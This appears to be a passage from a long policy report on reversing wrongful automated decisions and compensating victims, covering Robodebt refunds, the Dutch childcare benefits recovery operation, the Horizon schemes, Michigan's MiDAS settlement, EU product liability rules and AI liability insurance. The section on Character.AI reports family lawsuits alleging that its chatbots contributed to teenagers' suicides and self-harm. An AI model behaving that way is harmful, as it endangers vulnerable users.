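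By September 2020 the agency had also identified 5,833 people who were still repaying averaged debts through arrangements such as direct debits. It could not stop those payments, because only the customer could tell the bank to stop them. It moved most of these people to the front of the queue for refunds, but by November 54 former recipients were still paying and had not been refunded.

Refunds could also have caused tax problems, since they might have looked like new income. The Australian Taxation Office told people in its *Update on tax treatment of Services Australia income compliance program refunds* (2020) that the refunds were not taxable and that they did not need to amend old returns. This spared hundreds of thousands of people some paperwork, but it required a decision by a second agency.

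The deployer has less control over credit files and bankruptcies. Even after a bureau deletes a false default, a lender may still have a copy of the report, or may already have refused a mortgage because of it. Someone who went bankrupt over several debts stays bankrupt even if one of them turns out to be false. They usually have to ask a court to annul the bankruptcy, and by then a trustee may have sold their car or house to pay other creditors. The agency can at least give each person a letter confirming that the debt was false, and pay the court fees.

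### Designing decisions for bulk reversal

The most useful way for a deployer to prepare for bulk reversals before launch is to store a fallback for each decision, meaning the result that will apply if the deployer withdraws the system. For an existing benefit, the obvious fallback is the amount the person received before the system changed it. *The Fall of an Algorithm* describes a legal settlement in Idaho that guaranteed the original budgets of people whose home care an algorithm had cut.

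New decisions need more work. A university that uses software to rank applicants could have staff independently assess a random sample, and keep every application so that it can assess the rest later. The staff should do this before they see the software's output or learn what format it requires. Otherwise, their assessments may carry the same kind of imprint as the Bangladeshi grades.

A decision that could harm someone should also be provisional for a set period. During that time, the deployer would tell the person about it but not collect money, report a default or pass the result to anyone else. This reduces H, the harm of waiting, and can change whether cancelling or reviewing is better. In the earlier example, where 93% of debts were wrong, cancelling every debt costs $350 per case and reviewing costs $1,230. If a provisional debt does no harm during the review, reviewing costs only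 the $300 of staff time. It is then the less expensive option, and the agency can keep the valid debts. In practice, some harm will remain, because even a provisional accusation is frightening.

When the debt is real, the delay makes it harder to collect, since some people will spend the money or move abroad. For benefits, the rule has to be reversed so that the agency pays while it checks, because withholding a payment is itself the harmful step.

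Once a result has gone out, the deployer needs a way to correct every copy. If the decision record lists every recipient, including other programs within the same organisation, the system can send them all a correction and request confirmation. Staff can then follow up with any recipient that doesn't reply. The exam boards were able to distribute revised grades quickly, partly because UCAS already connected applicants with universities. A deployer that shares results through dozens of separate arrangements should test whether corrections get through before it relies on them.

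Finally, somebody needs the legal power to reopen decisions that are otherwise final. Services Australia had this power for most debts, but was unsure what to do about those that a tribunal had affirmed. Reversing the Horizon convictions required an Act of Parliament. A law that authorises an automated system could include a power to set aside a whole class of the system's decisions at any time, including those that people have appealed unsuccessfully.

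A minister could abuse such a power, for example by cancelling valid debts for a favoured group just before an election, or by reopening old cases to demand more money. The law could limit these risks by allowing changes only in the affected person's favour, and by requiring published reasons and the agreement of an independent body. For criminal convictions, that body should be a court with a procedure for ruling on a whole class of cases at once.

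## Compensation schemes

Reversing a decision gives people back what the deployer took, but it doesn't compensate them for an eviction or for years of worry about a false debt. Victims can sue individually for such losses. When there are thousands of victims, governments usually set up a compensation scheme instead, with its own rules and staff.

### What the designers have to choose

A scheme can pay people automatically, as Australia did with most Robodebt refunds, or wait for them to apply. It can give everyone the same sum or assess what each person lost. A scheme that assesses losses can require proof that the error caused them, or presume that it did. Victims will have little faith in rulings made by the organisation that wronged them. Accepting an offer can close the claim for good or leave the person free to ask for more.

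These choices trade speed against accuracy and cost. Suppose an error cost three people €5,000, €20,000 and €90,000, and the scheme's administrators are considering paying each of them a fixed sum of €30,000.

| Actual loss | Paid if staff assess everyone | Paid if everyone gets the fixed sum | Paid if people can choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| €5,000 | €5,000 | €30,000 | €30,000 |
| €20,000 | €20,000 | €30,000 | €30,000 |
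| €90,000 | €90,000 | €30,000 | €90,000 |
| Total | €115,000 | €90,000 | €150,000 |
| Assessments needed | 3 | 0 | 1 |

The fixed sum is quickest, and here it is also cheapest, but it leaves the person with the largest loss €60,000 short. Letting people choose between the fixed sum and an assessment covers that loss. However, it pays out €35,000 more than the three people lost, because those who lost less than €30,000 take the fixed sum and those who lost more ask for an assessment. It also avoids two assessments, so it costs less than assessing everyone if an assessment costs more than €17,500. Having a clerk check payslips costs far less than that, but having lawyers and medical experts argue about the cause of a breakdown could cost more.

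Offering a choice also shortens the queue for people who need an assessment. But it works only if claimants have a fair idea of what they lost. Someone who doesn't realise that their claim is worth €90,000 may settle it for €30,000, so a scheme that offers a choice should pay for independent advice before claimants decide.

### The Dutch recovery operation

The Dutch cabinet decided in 2020 to compensate parents wronged in the childcare benefits scandal. It expected several thousand victims and ended up paying 44,000 people, according to NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026).

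Parents had to register themselves, and most had until the end of 2023. The tax authority knew whom it had asked for money, but some of its demands were correct. Parents were often victims because of how officials had handled their cases, for example by stopping the benefit without reviewing the case individually or refusing it over a trivial irregularity. The files were incomplete on this, so staff needed to hear from the parents. A smaller scheme covers other benefits, such as housing benefit. It mainly compensates people whom officials had wrongly accused of intent or gross negligence and refused a payment plan. It pays without an application because the agency running it already knows who qualifies.

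Sandra Palmen, the junior finance minister in charge of the operation, reports figures for the end of 2025 in the 22nd progress report to parliament, *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen* (2026). Parents had submitted 69,577 registrations, and the agency had finished with 69,218 of them, including those of 9,062 people who had withdrawn before a full assessment. The agency had recognised 43,753 parents as victims.

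Each registration went through a quick first check and then, unless the parent withdrew, a full assessment. In the assessment, a personal caseworker reviewed the benefit year by year, recorded the parent's account, and apologised on the government's behalf if the parent was a victim. The compensation formula adds 25% of the amount the parent wrongly lost, for material damage, and €500 for every half-year the problem lasted, for distress. Everyone the agency recognises as a victim gets at least €30,000.

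About 60% of recognised parents received exactly €30,000, the scheme's minimum, and the average was €40,418. Leaving interest aside, a parent who wrongly lost €8,000 and waited ten years for a decision would get the €8,000 back plus €2,000 and €10,000 under the formula. The scheme raises that €20,000 total to €30,000. With the same wait, the formula exceeds the minimum only for losses above €16,000.

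The quick check missed many eligible parents. Tweede Kamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2026), a set of ministerial answers to the Dutch lower house, reports that 14,805 parents failed it but later passed the full assessment, about a third of everyone the agency recognised. Another 5,286 parents gave up after failing the first check. Of those who carried on, roughly two in five qualified. If the same share of those who gave up would have qualified, more than 2,000 eligible parents went unpaid, although parents with weak claims were probably more likely to stop.

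Formal objections to the agency's decisions have created a second backlog. By the end of 2025 the agency had received 19,903 objections, and 8,703 were still open. It fully or partly upheld 37% of the objections it ruled on, usually because it had to correct the calculation or look at a year it had skipped. The law allows 12 weeks for the whole decision, with one six-week extension, but in late 2025 the outside committee that advises on objections took an average of 21 weeks just to give its advice.

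Parents can ask a court to set a deadline when the agency is late. Courts had set 17,937 deadlines by the end of 2025, and the agency had missed 14,083 of them. It had paid more than €59 million in penalties for lateness. In June 2026 the Council of State, the country's highest administrative court, concluded that the penalties no longer worked as an incentive. A penalty can make an agency prioritize a case, but it doesn't help recruit senior lawyers, which this agency had been failing to do.

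The whole operation had cost about €6.9 billion by the end of 2025, including €1.7 billion for basic compensation. The rest covers the government's other promises to these families, including payments to children, debt relief and help from local councils, as well as the staff to run the operation. The total comes to about €158,000 per recognised parent. The budget through 2028 is €11.3 billion.

### Claims for further damage

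Parents who lost a job, a home or their health can claim more than the basic payment, provided they went through the full assessment. This excluded the 3,337 who took €30,000 after the first check and stopped there. Originally, a committee assessed each of these losses individually. Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (12 February 2026) reports that about 9,000 parents were waiting for the committee, which could handle about 900 a year. At that rate, the last parent in the queue would wait about ten years.

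Since December 2025 the government has therefore steered parents towards two faster routes, which use the same list of fixed amounts for different kinds of loss. SGH, a foundation that Princess Laurentien set up, runs one. Parents tell their story to a "listening writer", and analysts work out a sum from it. The other is MijnHerstel ("My Recovery"), a government website where parents enter their losses themselves.

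The burden of proof on both routes is light. According to Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026) of 17 March, a parent only has to show that an event such as a job loss plausibly happened, and sometimes an explanation is enough. The scheme then presumes that the demands to repay benefits caused it. The presumption doesn't automatically cover parents who repaid less than €2,000 a year for one or two years. They need some sign that even this sum seriously affected them, such as an income at subsistence level.

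Parents whose losses don't fit the list can ask for an individual calculation, in which they have to show that both the cause and the amount are plausible. The result may be lower than the fixed offer, and they can't go back to that offer afterwards. This keeps the queue short by discouraging speculative requests. It also pressures parents with large losses and poor paperwork, who may accept too little because they can't afford to risk losing the fixed offer.

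Progress is far behind schedule. SGH was supposed to complete 14,000 settlements in 2025 but completed about 1,300, partly because fewer parents came to it than expected. Its settlements average more than €76,000. 1848.nl's *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen over de periode januari t/m juni 2026 (23e VGR)* (2026), the covering letter to the next progress report, says payments through MijnHerstel are speeding up, but only about 75 parents had signed a settlement there by early July. More than 20,000 parents had applied for further damages by June, and the ministry expects about 26,000 to apply in total.

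The government aims to compensate everyone by the end of 2027. In September 2026, SGH was closing about 300 cases a month and needed to close at least 675, according to Dagblad010's *Vertraging dreigt bij toeslagenherstel, Palmen grijpt weer in* (2026). At 300 a month, the work would last until the summer of 2029. Parents were by then waiting 180 days for SGH to take up their claim, according to a newspaper report that Moinat, a member of parliament, cited in questions to the minister (*De opnieuw opgelopen vertraging bij de hersteloperatie toeslagen*, 2026). Palmen set up a taskforce. In October, Dagblad010's *Geïrriteerde Kamer wil concrete actie sneller toeslagenherstel* (2026) reported that the government would probably miss its target and that a year's delay would cost about €200 million.

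### Did the scheme pay 20,000 people who were not victims?

In June 2026 the newspaper NRC reported that at least 20,000 of the people paid had never been victims. According to NL Times, NRC relied on seven people closely involved in the operation and on internal emails and memos.

The disputed cases involve missing letters. The tax authority sometimes stopped a benefit because a parent hadn't answered a request for evidence. If the parent later said the request had never arrived, and the recovery agency could find no copy, the agency accepted the parent's account. It could find copies only of letters sent since 2017, so for earlier years the parent's word was usually enough. But the tax authority also had a register of letters sent and replies received, which government auditors have since found reliable. NRC's sources said that ministers knew about the register and blocked its use. The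 ministry says that staff had raised doubts about the generous policy for years, but that it received concrete information about the register only in the summer of 2024.

Palmen called NRC's account "incorrect and incomplete" in *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (Ministerie van Financiën, 3 July 2026). She argued that the register records only that a standard letter went out, not how the parent responded. Some parents had handed in documents at a tax office, but staff didn't always process them properly. Once the agency had recognised someone because of a missing letter, it stopped looking for other signs of unfair treatment, so a parent who did get the letter might still qualify on other grounds. Only reassessing everyone could establish the true number, and Palmen refused to do that. The government had promised parents that they would not have to repay the money.

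This answer shows that NRC's figure is unproven, but gives no reason to think the real figure is small. At the minimum payment, 20,000 mistakes would have cost €600 million, about 9% of all spending by the end of 2025. The true cost would be higher because recognition also gave families access to debt relief and payments for their children.

A stricter test would probably have refused some real victims. If NRC is right, about 24,000 of the people paid were real victims and the other 20,000 were not. A test that kept out all 20,000 but also turned away 5% of the real victims would have refused 1,200 of them. That test is the better policy unless refusing a real victim is more than about 17 times as bad as paying someone who isn't one. If it turned away a third of the real victims, as the quick check may have done, it would have refused 8,000, and the threshold would fall to 2.5. After a scandal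 in which the state had called innocent parents fraudsters, many people would accept a ratio of 2.5, but 17 is harder to defend.

Checking a reliable register and then asking the parent about it would probably have produced an error rate closer to 5% than to a third. The generous rule made sense in 2020, when officials believed the records were missing, but less sense once they had concrete information that the records existed. About 19,000 registrations were still awaiting an outcome at the end of August 2024. Using the register then would have set those parents a harder test than earlier applicants faced, which is a real objection. But the government has created a similar inequality anyway by using the register in objections and appeals. A parent contesting a rejection can now face evidence that nobody checked for the thousands of parents the agency had already accepted.

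By the end of 2025, an independent committee had reviewed 34,510 proposed rejections. It disagreed with the agency in just over 3% of the cases it reviewed that year. It did not review approvals, so it could catch only wrongful rejections. If auditors had also checked a random sample of approvals every month, they could have found the problem with the letters years earlier without delaying payments.

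Palmen is right not to demand repayment now. The state told these families that it had wronged them, and many will have spent the money. Billing them €30,000 based on an administrative record would repeat much of the original scandal.

### The Horizon schemes

Britain ended up with four main schemes for victims of Horizon. A person's scheme depended on whether they had been convicted, how the conviction was overturned, and whether they had joined the group lawsuit that exposed the bugs. In all four, claimants can now choose between an individual assessment and a fixed sum, which is £75,000 for people who were never convicted and £600,000 for people whose convictions were quashed by a court or Parliament.

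The Post Office opened a scheme for people without convictions in 2020, and at first assessed every claim. The government did not introduce the fixed £75,000 offer there until 2024, and it then topped up the payments of people who had already settled for less. The top-ups were fair to early claimants and removed a reason to delay settling. Such delays became a problem in the Netherlands, where some parents put off their claims because the government kept adding new routes to compensation.

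Legal costs can take most of a settlement. In 2019 the Post Office settled the group lawsuit by 555 sub-postmasters for £57.75 million. Most of it went to their lawyers and the investors who had funded the case, leaving each sub-postmaster about £20,000. The settlement also closed their claims, so the people who had done the most to prove that Horizon was faulty couldn't use the compensation scheme that opened the following year. The government eventually had to create a separate one for them. When victims settle before the full facts are known, the agreement should let them reopen the claim if later payments to others are much higher.

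By June 2025, more than five years after the lawsuit ended, the government had paid more than £1 billion to just over 7,300 people across the schemes. In a report the following month, Sir Wyn Williams, the retired judge who led the public inquiry into Horizon, recommended free legal advice for claimants deciding whether to take the £75,000. The largest scheme had not offered them this advice. Without it, a sub-postmaster who lost a house and a business has to guess whether the claim is worth £50,000 or £500,000.

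A £75,000 payment is generous to someone who paid £5,000 to cover a shortfall. But the Post Office's records are unreliable evidence of who lost what, and the legal fees for disputing £5,000 can easily exceed that amount. The offer works least well for people with large losses who are too old or tired to argue, because they have less time to wait for a better result.

The National Audit Office reviewed British government compensation schemes in 2024 and found no central, coordinated approach to setting them up. Each department designed its scheme largely from scratch, which made the schemes slow and inconsistent. Williams proposed a permanent public body to run future schemes. The Dutch government is working on a permanent team with a more limited role, which would advise on new recovery operations and collect lessons from old ones. Palmen visited Britain in October 2025 to talk to people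 involved in the Horizon case and two other scandals.

A permanent body would have staff and rules ready on the first day, and would be independent of the organisation at fault. But it couldn't supply the facts about a particular system, so the deployer has to keep them. A compensation office with incomplete files will have to choose between believing claimants and refusing them, as the Dutch agency had to.

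### Losses that money does not restore

No list of compensation amounts can cover every harm. The Dutch Ministry of Finance accepted in its February letter that for some parents and children no sum could fully make up for the government's mistakes.

The clearest example is the victims' children whom the authorities took into care. A committee led by Mariëtte Hamer examined these cases in *Erfenis van onrecht* ("Legacy of Injustice"), and the cabinet responded in June 2025 with measures for these young people. The progress letter *Voortgang Uithuisplaatsingen Kinderopvangtoeslagaffaire (UHP KOT)* (1848.nl, 2026) acknowledges that government interventions had accumulated in these families, beginning with the wrongful debts.

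Nobody can say for certain which children would have stayed at home without the scandal. In 2022, CBS, the Dutch statistics office, compared victims' families with similar ones and found no sign that being a victim had made a child's removal more likely. That finding is an average, so the debts may still have been the deciding factor in some families, but a scheme that required proof of this would probably pay almost no one. In November 2026, a court in The Hague ruled on harm to children, but the case concerned one family, so the ruling doesn't settle what the state owes anyone else.

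All children of recognised parents can get up to €10,000, depending on their age, whether or not they were taken into care. The agency had paid 115,368 children by the end of 2025. Basing the payment on age avoids any argument about causes, but a child who spent years in foster care gets the same as a sibling of the same age who stayed at home. Any larger sum for lost family income goes to the parent, even if the parent and child are no longer in contact.

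Illness is easier to put a price on, because it leads to medical bills and lost wages. But it is hard to prove that a debt caused an illness, particularly a condition such as depression, which is common among people with money problems of any kind. The Dutch fixed-amount routes avoid this difficulty by presuming that the debt was the cause. A parent whose illness led to very high medical costs or permanently lower earnings may need the individual calculation, which makes no such presumption, so the people with the worst illnesses can face the heaviest burden of proof.

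When a victim dies, the scheme has to find out who is entitled to the money, and its own rules may differ from inheritance law. At the end of 2025, the Dutch scheme for relatives of deceased parents covered 541 parents and 1,162 relatives, and only 305 of the relatives had a final decision. Slow schemes make this problem worse, because more claimants die while they wait.

A few losses that look permanent can be partly reversed without money. Some Dutch families moved abroad because of the scandal and lost their place on the waiting list for social housing. Some housing associations have agreed to restore the waiting time of families who return, which can put them near the top of the list. This is much more useful to those families than a payment for the lost years would be. By the end of 2025, 185 parents or families had moved back with the operation's help. Compensation schemes should look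 for similar remedies, though each depends on another organisation agreeing to change its records.

### What moral repair adds to payment

Wong and Rieder want deployers to follow a correction with moral repair, which means naming who was responsible, admitting the wrong and giving assurances for the future. The philosopher Margaret Urban Walker used the term earlier, in a 2006 book, for the work of rebuilding trust and shared standards between people after a wrong.

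The case for naming who was responsible is that a wrongful decision does more than cost the victim money. Someone falsely accused of fraud learns that the state thinks they are a cheat and didn't consider them worth a telephone call. Repaying the money doesn't address that judgement. With an automated system, there may be no obvious person to be angry with, since the programmer, the manager and the minister can each blame one of the others. Naming who was responsible means that somebody has to answer to the victim.

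If people value being heard separately from money, they should be willing to give something up for it. The Dutch operation comes close to testing this. SGH and MijnHerstel calculate payments by the same rules. MijnHerstel can make an offer within about a month, while SGH takes three times as long and has a waiting list in some regions, but at SGH somebody listens to the parents' story. Dagblad010 reported that four in five parents chose SGH.

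That is decent evidence, but it has other possible explanations. SGH opened first and had a large backlog of interested parents. Lawyers may have recommended the route they knew, and some parents may expect a trained writer to uncover losses they would have left off a form. Many probably didn't want to deal with a website run by the government that had wronged them. This last reason supports Wong and Rieder, because it suggests that lost trust now has practical consequences.

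Satisfaction surveys partly support this. In the third quarter of 2025, parents gave the full assessment an average of 7.1 out of 10 and their personal caseworker 8.2. Parents who had filed objections also generally found the staff sympathetic, but in the next quarter 41% gave the objection procedure a failing mark, and only 47% thought the final decision did justice to their situation. The comparison is rough because people who object are already unhappy, but it suggests that sympathetic staff don't make up for a decision people think is wrong.

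Admitting the wrong specifically is cheaper and may do more than a general apology. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights has ruled on 31 individual complaints of discrimination against the Dutch benefits office. It found indirect discrimination in 27 and direct discrimination in one. Those parents have an independent finding about their own cases. The benefits office offered a personal conversation to everyone who completed the procedure, and 19 accepted.

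Assurances are the hardest part to make credible. Citizens have good reason to doubt a government that promises to treat them properly but misses almost four out of five deadlines set by its own courts. Paying on time is therefore part of moral repair, but the listening delays payment because SGH has too few writers. In the October debate, Palmen asked people following it to come forward and help.

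A scheme could ease this conflict by paying the fixed amounts first, on a short form, and then offering the conversation to anyone who wanted it. Parents could add any losses that came up in the conversation to their claim. Those who struggle with forms would need help earlier, and some parents would probably resent being paid before anyone had listened to them. But a family in debt could pay its bills while it waited for a writer.

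## Who pays, and whether the money will be there

The Dutch state can fund its compensation scheme from taxes, but a company may not have enough money to pay for the harm it caused, and a government may be immune from paying. Victims also may not know whom to sue, like the stranger whom the property company's agent mistook for a tenant. In *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan separate this last problem from insolvency because economists had often treated the two as one. The problems need different remedies, because an agent identifier can lead a victim to the right company but can't make it solvent, and insurance is little use to someone who doesn't know whose insurer to contact.

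### Firms with too little to lose

Lawyers call a firm "judgment proof" if it owns less than a court might order it to pay. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) showed that such firms leave victims unpaid and have too little reason to prevent accidents.

Suppose a company has $10 million in assets, and its AI agent has a 5% chance each year of causing $100 million of harm. A safety measure costing $1 million a year would cut that chance to 1%. The measure would prevent an average of $4 million of harm a year (4% of $100 million), so it is well worth buying. But the company can't lose more than its $10 million, so the measure would save it an average of only $400,000 a year, and it won't buy the measure if it considers only its own costs.

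The same gap distorts the decision to launch. Without the measure, the agent causes an average of $5 million in harm a year, of which the company expects to pay $500,000. If the agent earns $2 million a year, the company will launch it, although everyone else loses far more than the company gains.

Under strict liability, a firm pays for the harm it causes however careful it was, and the measure is worth buying only if the firm has more than $25 million. Under a negligence rule, a firm that takes proper care owes nothing, so the measure removes the whole 5% risk of having to pay, and the threshold falls to $20 million. The company with $10 million would not buy the measure under either rule.

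The company also has little reason to buy insurance. Nine-tenths of the premium for $100 million of cover would pay for losses that its victims would otherwise bear. Shavell's model leaves out reputation and conscience, which make many firms more careful than it predicts, but a start-up that expects to succeed or fail within two years may not care much about its reputation.

### Suing the state of Michigan

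A state has the money, so the main obstacle for people it harms is the law. In June 2022 the US Supreme Court made it almost impossible to sue for damages directly under the federal constitution, according to the Federalist Society's *State Court Docket Watch* (2022). A few weeks later, Michigan's highest court allowed such suits under the state's own constitution in the MiDAS case.

In *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), the Michigan Supreme Court held that people can claim damages from the state for violating their constitutional rights. They cannot do so if the constitution gives another branch of government the job of enforcing the right, or if another branch has already provided a remedy that protects the right at least as well as a lawsuit would. The Institute for Justice's *Michigan* notes that the court held in a separate opinion that governmental immunity is no defence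 to such claims.

Justice Viviano, dissenting, argued that only the legislature may create a right to sue for money. He added that the test gives legislators no guidance, since a remedy will count as adequate only if it is the one the judges would have chosen. Justice Welch, who joined the majority, thought the legislature could limit the state's liability by providing substantial remedies of its own, even if they didn't fully compensate everyone. On her reading, a state has good reason to write a remedy into the law that authorises an automated system.

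The state settled for $20 million three months after the ruling, but the money reached few of the people MiDAS had accused. The agency initially estimated that the system had affected at least 40,000 people. According to MIRS's *Judge Gives Final OK To UIA Fraud Lawsuit Settlement* (2024), only 8,205 were eligible and 3,206 filed claims. The main reason was a time limit. Claimants had six months from the first seizure of their money, and Bauserman sued in September 2015, so the settlement excluded the people who had waited longest, those whose money the agency had first taken before 9 March that year.

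After lawyers' fees of about $6.6 million and other costs, $13.2 million remained, or about $4,100 per claimant. Claimants got an average of $1,923 for economic loss and a supplement of $1,139. Their lawyers said that everyone would receive more than the agency had seized, which is a good result for a class action. Another 969 awards went to claimants who had suffered hardships such as bankruptcy or eviction. These averaged $4,131, which is very little for losing a home. The figures don't quite add up to the total, so they are approximate.

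The legislature provided the $20 million, so the payment may have had little effect on the officials who ran the system. The same agency later agreed to a $55 million settlement for wrongly demanding pandemic benefits back from more than 23,000 people, according to FOX 2 Detroit's *Approval of $55M Michigan class-action lawsuit involving unemployment payments delayed a month*.

### The case for a duty of care

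In Britain and Australia, people wronged by a benefits system usually have to rely on ordinary tort law. The Robodebt claimants could recover their payments by arguing that the government had no right to keep them. Damages for other losses were harder to get. As Beach explained when he approved the second settlement, misfeasance in public office requires proof of an official's state of mind about both the unlawfulness and the harm. Negligence requires only carelessness, but the claimant must first show that the department owed them a duty of care.

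Qian (2025), in *Challenging a 'Hurt First, Fix Later' Algorithmic System*, argues that courts should recognise this duty, and draws on two English cases. In *Home Office v Dorset Yacht* (1970), three officers went to bed and left the young offenders in their charge unsupervised. The court treated the decision to run an open institution as policy, but held the authorities responsible for careless supervision. By analogy, a government may choose to automate fraud checks but must take care in running them. In *Dutton v Bognor Regis* (1972), a council inspector had carelessly approved a building. Lord Denning reasoned that the council's extensive control over building work obliged it to use that control carefully. Qian extends this reasoning to software design, because a welfare agency controls the whole process and recipients can do almost nothing about it.

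The House of Lords later overruled *Dutton* on whether a claimant can recover purely financial loss, and courts now rely less on the distinction between policy and operational decisions. Judges also worry about a large number of claims and about diverting public money from services. The judge who approved the first Robodebt settlement doubted that the claimants could have established a duty of care.

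Qian replies that the reasoning in an overruled case can still be useful, and that control and vulnerability matter more here than the fear of litigation. This argument works well for a recipient who became ill, but is less convincing for the typical false debt, which is a purely financial loss, the point on which *Dutton* failed. The fear of litigation is also weaker than it looks, since many claims usually mean that the agency made the same mistake thousands of times. A statute could address both problems by giving people a fixed payment for each unlawful debt, without proof of carelessness, and leaving larger losses to the courts.

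### The EU's new product liability rules

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. Member states have until that date to write it into national law. If a country misses that deadline, victims there generally can't enforce the directive itself against a private company.

The directive explicitly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. A manufacturer is liable for harm from a defect even if it was careful, and remains liable for defects that its later updates introduce. Free and open-source software is exempt if nobody supplies it commercially.

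The rules on evidence help victims most. Someone with a plausible claim can ask a court to order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, and if the manufacturer refuses, the court presumes the product was defective. The court also presumes a defect if the product broke safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm, or obviously malfunctioned in normal use. Where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a victim may need to show only that a defect, or its link to the harm, is likely. The manufacturer can rebut all these presumptions. English sub-postmasters faced nearly the reverse, a presumption that the Horizon software worked properly.

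But the directive covers only death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), property damage and data loss. It excludes property and data used for professional purposes. Financial loss, discrimination and breaches of privacy aren't grounds for a claim on their own, so the directive wouldn't cover most of the harm in the public scandals.

| Harm | Would the directive cover it? |
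|---|---|
| A false debt or a seized tax refund | No |
| Discrimination in choosing whom to investigate | No |
| A wrongful conviction | No, apart from any resulting illness |
| A lost job or university place | No |
| Depression that a doctor has diagnosed | Possibly, if a defect in the software caused it |

It is doubtful that even the last row applies to a benefits agency. The directive mainly targets manufacturers, and an agency that writes software for its own use is probably not putting a product into service commercially. Robodebt's software also worked as the department intended. The policy it carried out was unlawful, but it would be odd to call that a product defect.

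A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive of 2022, would have filled part of this gap. It would have made deployers as well as manufacturers easier to sue under national rules on fault, for any loss those rules recognise. Courts could have ordered disclosure about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presumed that a proven fault had caused the system's output. The European Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement. Victims of a false debt must therefore rely on existing national law, or on the right to compensation for unlawful use of personal data.

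The new directive also doesn't require manufacturers to be able to pay. If one is insolvent, member states may compensate its victims through a special scheme, but they don't have to.

### What Character.AI's creditors can expect

Character.AI, whose chatbots imitate fictional characters and other personalities, filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. Families had sued it, alleging that its chatbots contributed to teenagers' suicides and self-harm. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) reports that potential liabilities from lawsuits and high running costs contributed to the collapse. The company was losing $8–9 million a month in August. Three years earlier, investors had valued it at $1 billion, so a check of its finances then would have been reassuring.

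Character.AI filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy with more than $50 million in debt and planned to auction its assets, starting with a $20 million bid from Disney, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*.

Bankruptcy normally halts lawsuits against a company. People with injury claims then rank with other unsecured creditors, behind lenders with collateral and the costs of the bankruptcy. A buyer can often acquire the business without its old liabilities, so claimants may have to share whatever the sale raises. The early filings that Bot Mutiny reviewed didn't address how the bankruptcy would treat the lawsuits.

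Suppose, for example, that a sale raises $32 million and $12 million goes to secured lenders and costs, leaving $20 million. Ordinary creditors are owed $50 million, and the court values the injury claims at another $50 million. Both groups get 20 cents on the dollar, so a family with a $5 million claim receives $1 million.

Suppose the company also had $20 million of liability insurance covering these claims. The insurance money generally goes to the injured people, who don't have to share it with cloud providers and landlords. The family would get $2 million from the insurer and 25 cents on the dollar for the other $3 million, or $2.75 million in total.

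A solvent co-defendant can help even more. Several families sued both Character.AI and Google, which had licensed Character.AI's technology and hired its founders. In January 2026 both companies agreed to settle a group of these cases. Shavell discusses extending liability in this way to parties connected to the injurer. Doing so reduces risk only if those parties can influence what the injurer does, so it suits a parent company or a controlling investor better than a distant supplier.

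### Securing the money before launch

| Method | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Insurance | An insurer pays valid claims up to a limit | Exclusions may remove the most likely claims |
| Bond | The deployer deposits money, or a guarantor promises it | It ties up capital or credit |
| Industry fund | Deployers pay a levy, and the fund pays victims whose deployer can't | Careful firms subsidise careless ones |
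| Vendor indemnity | The AI vendor reimburses the deployer for certain claims | Victims usually can't enforce it, and the vendor may also fail |

A full cash bond is safest for victims but very expensive. In the earlier example, a company that borrowed $100 million at 8% to deposit as a bond would pay $8 million a year. If it bought the safety measure, a fair insurance premium would be $1 million, plus the insurer's costs and profit. For the same reason, Shavell warns that requiring firms to hold a minimum amount of assets shuts out some firms that could pay for the risk they create. The company with $10 million could afford the premium but could not meet a $100 million asset requirement.

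An industry fund works best as a backstop. Shavell gives the example of a New Jersey fund, partly financed by insurers, for car accident victims who could not collect from the driver. A fund could also pay people harmed by an agent that nobody can identify, which the other three methods can't do.

An indemnity moves a loss from one company to another, so it helps a victim only if the deployer couldn't otherwise pay. The best-known indemnities in the AI industry cover copyright claims, and contracts often cap a vendor's other liabilities at roughly what the customer paid in a year. Under such a cap, a deployer that pays $50,000 a year for an agent could recover only about $50,000 from its vendor for a $5 million mistake.

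Something like a bond could be useful even for governments, which don't need insurance against insolvency. Australia recovered about $751 million from about 381,000 people through unlawful Robodebts, according to Beach. If the department had kept this money in a separate account until a court approved the method, ministers could not have counted it as savings and would have had less reason to defend the scheme.

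### What insurers offered and excluded

Most older business policies don't mention AI, so whether they cover an agent's mistake depends on their general wording. Insurers have begun to remove that uncertainty, often by excluding AI. Verisk, which writes standard policy forms for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a broader exclusion, for several types of liability policy, that applies to any use of AI. In November 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Berkley, AIG and Great American had asked US regulators for permission to exclude AI risks, though AIG said it had no plans at the time to use its exclusions.

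Insurers have reason to be nervous about covering AI agents, because one faulty model update could make thousands of customers' agents fail in the same week. House fires in different cities, by comparison, are mostly independent.

Specialist companies have begun to insure AI risks. In 2025 Armilla, a Canadian company, began selling a policy backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London that covers legal claims when an AI tool performs worse than expected. The policy would suit a chatbot whose accuracy had declined, but it might not help if the system had been wrong from the start in a way its tests missed, as Robodebt's averaging was. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up launched the same year, combines insurance for agents with a safety standard and audits. A deployer should check whether its policy covers purely financial losses to outsiders, because a mistaken debt or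 default usually causes that kind of loss.

### Whether insurance makes deployers careless

A deployer whose insurer will pay for everything has less reason to prevent harm. Consider an uninsured company with $30 million in assets and a 5% annual risk of an accident. A $1 million safety measure would cut that risk to 1%, saving the company $1.2 million a year in expected losses, so it buys the measure. If the law then requires full insurance and the insurer charges everyone the same premium, the measure no longer saves the company anything, so the company drops it. Victims will be paid, but the risk of an accident returns to 5%.

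One reply is to add a deductible, the part of each claim that the insured company pays itself. Here the deductible would have to exceed $25 million to make the measure worth buying. The company with $30 million could pay that, but the one with $10 million couldn't, so deductibles work worst for the firms that most need insurance.

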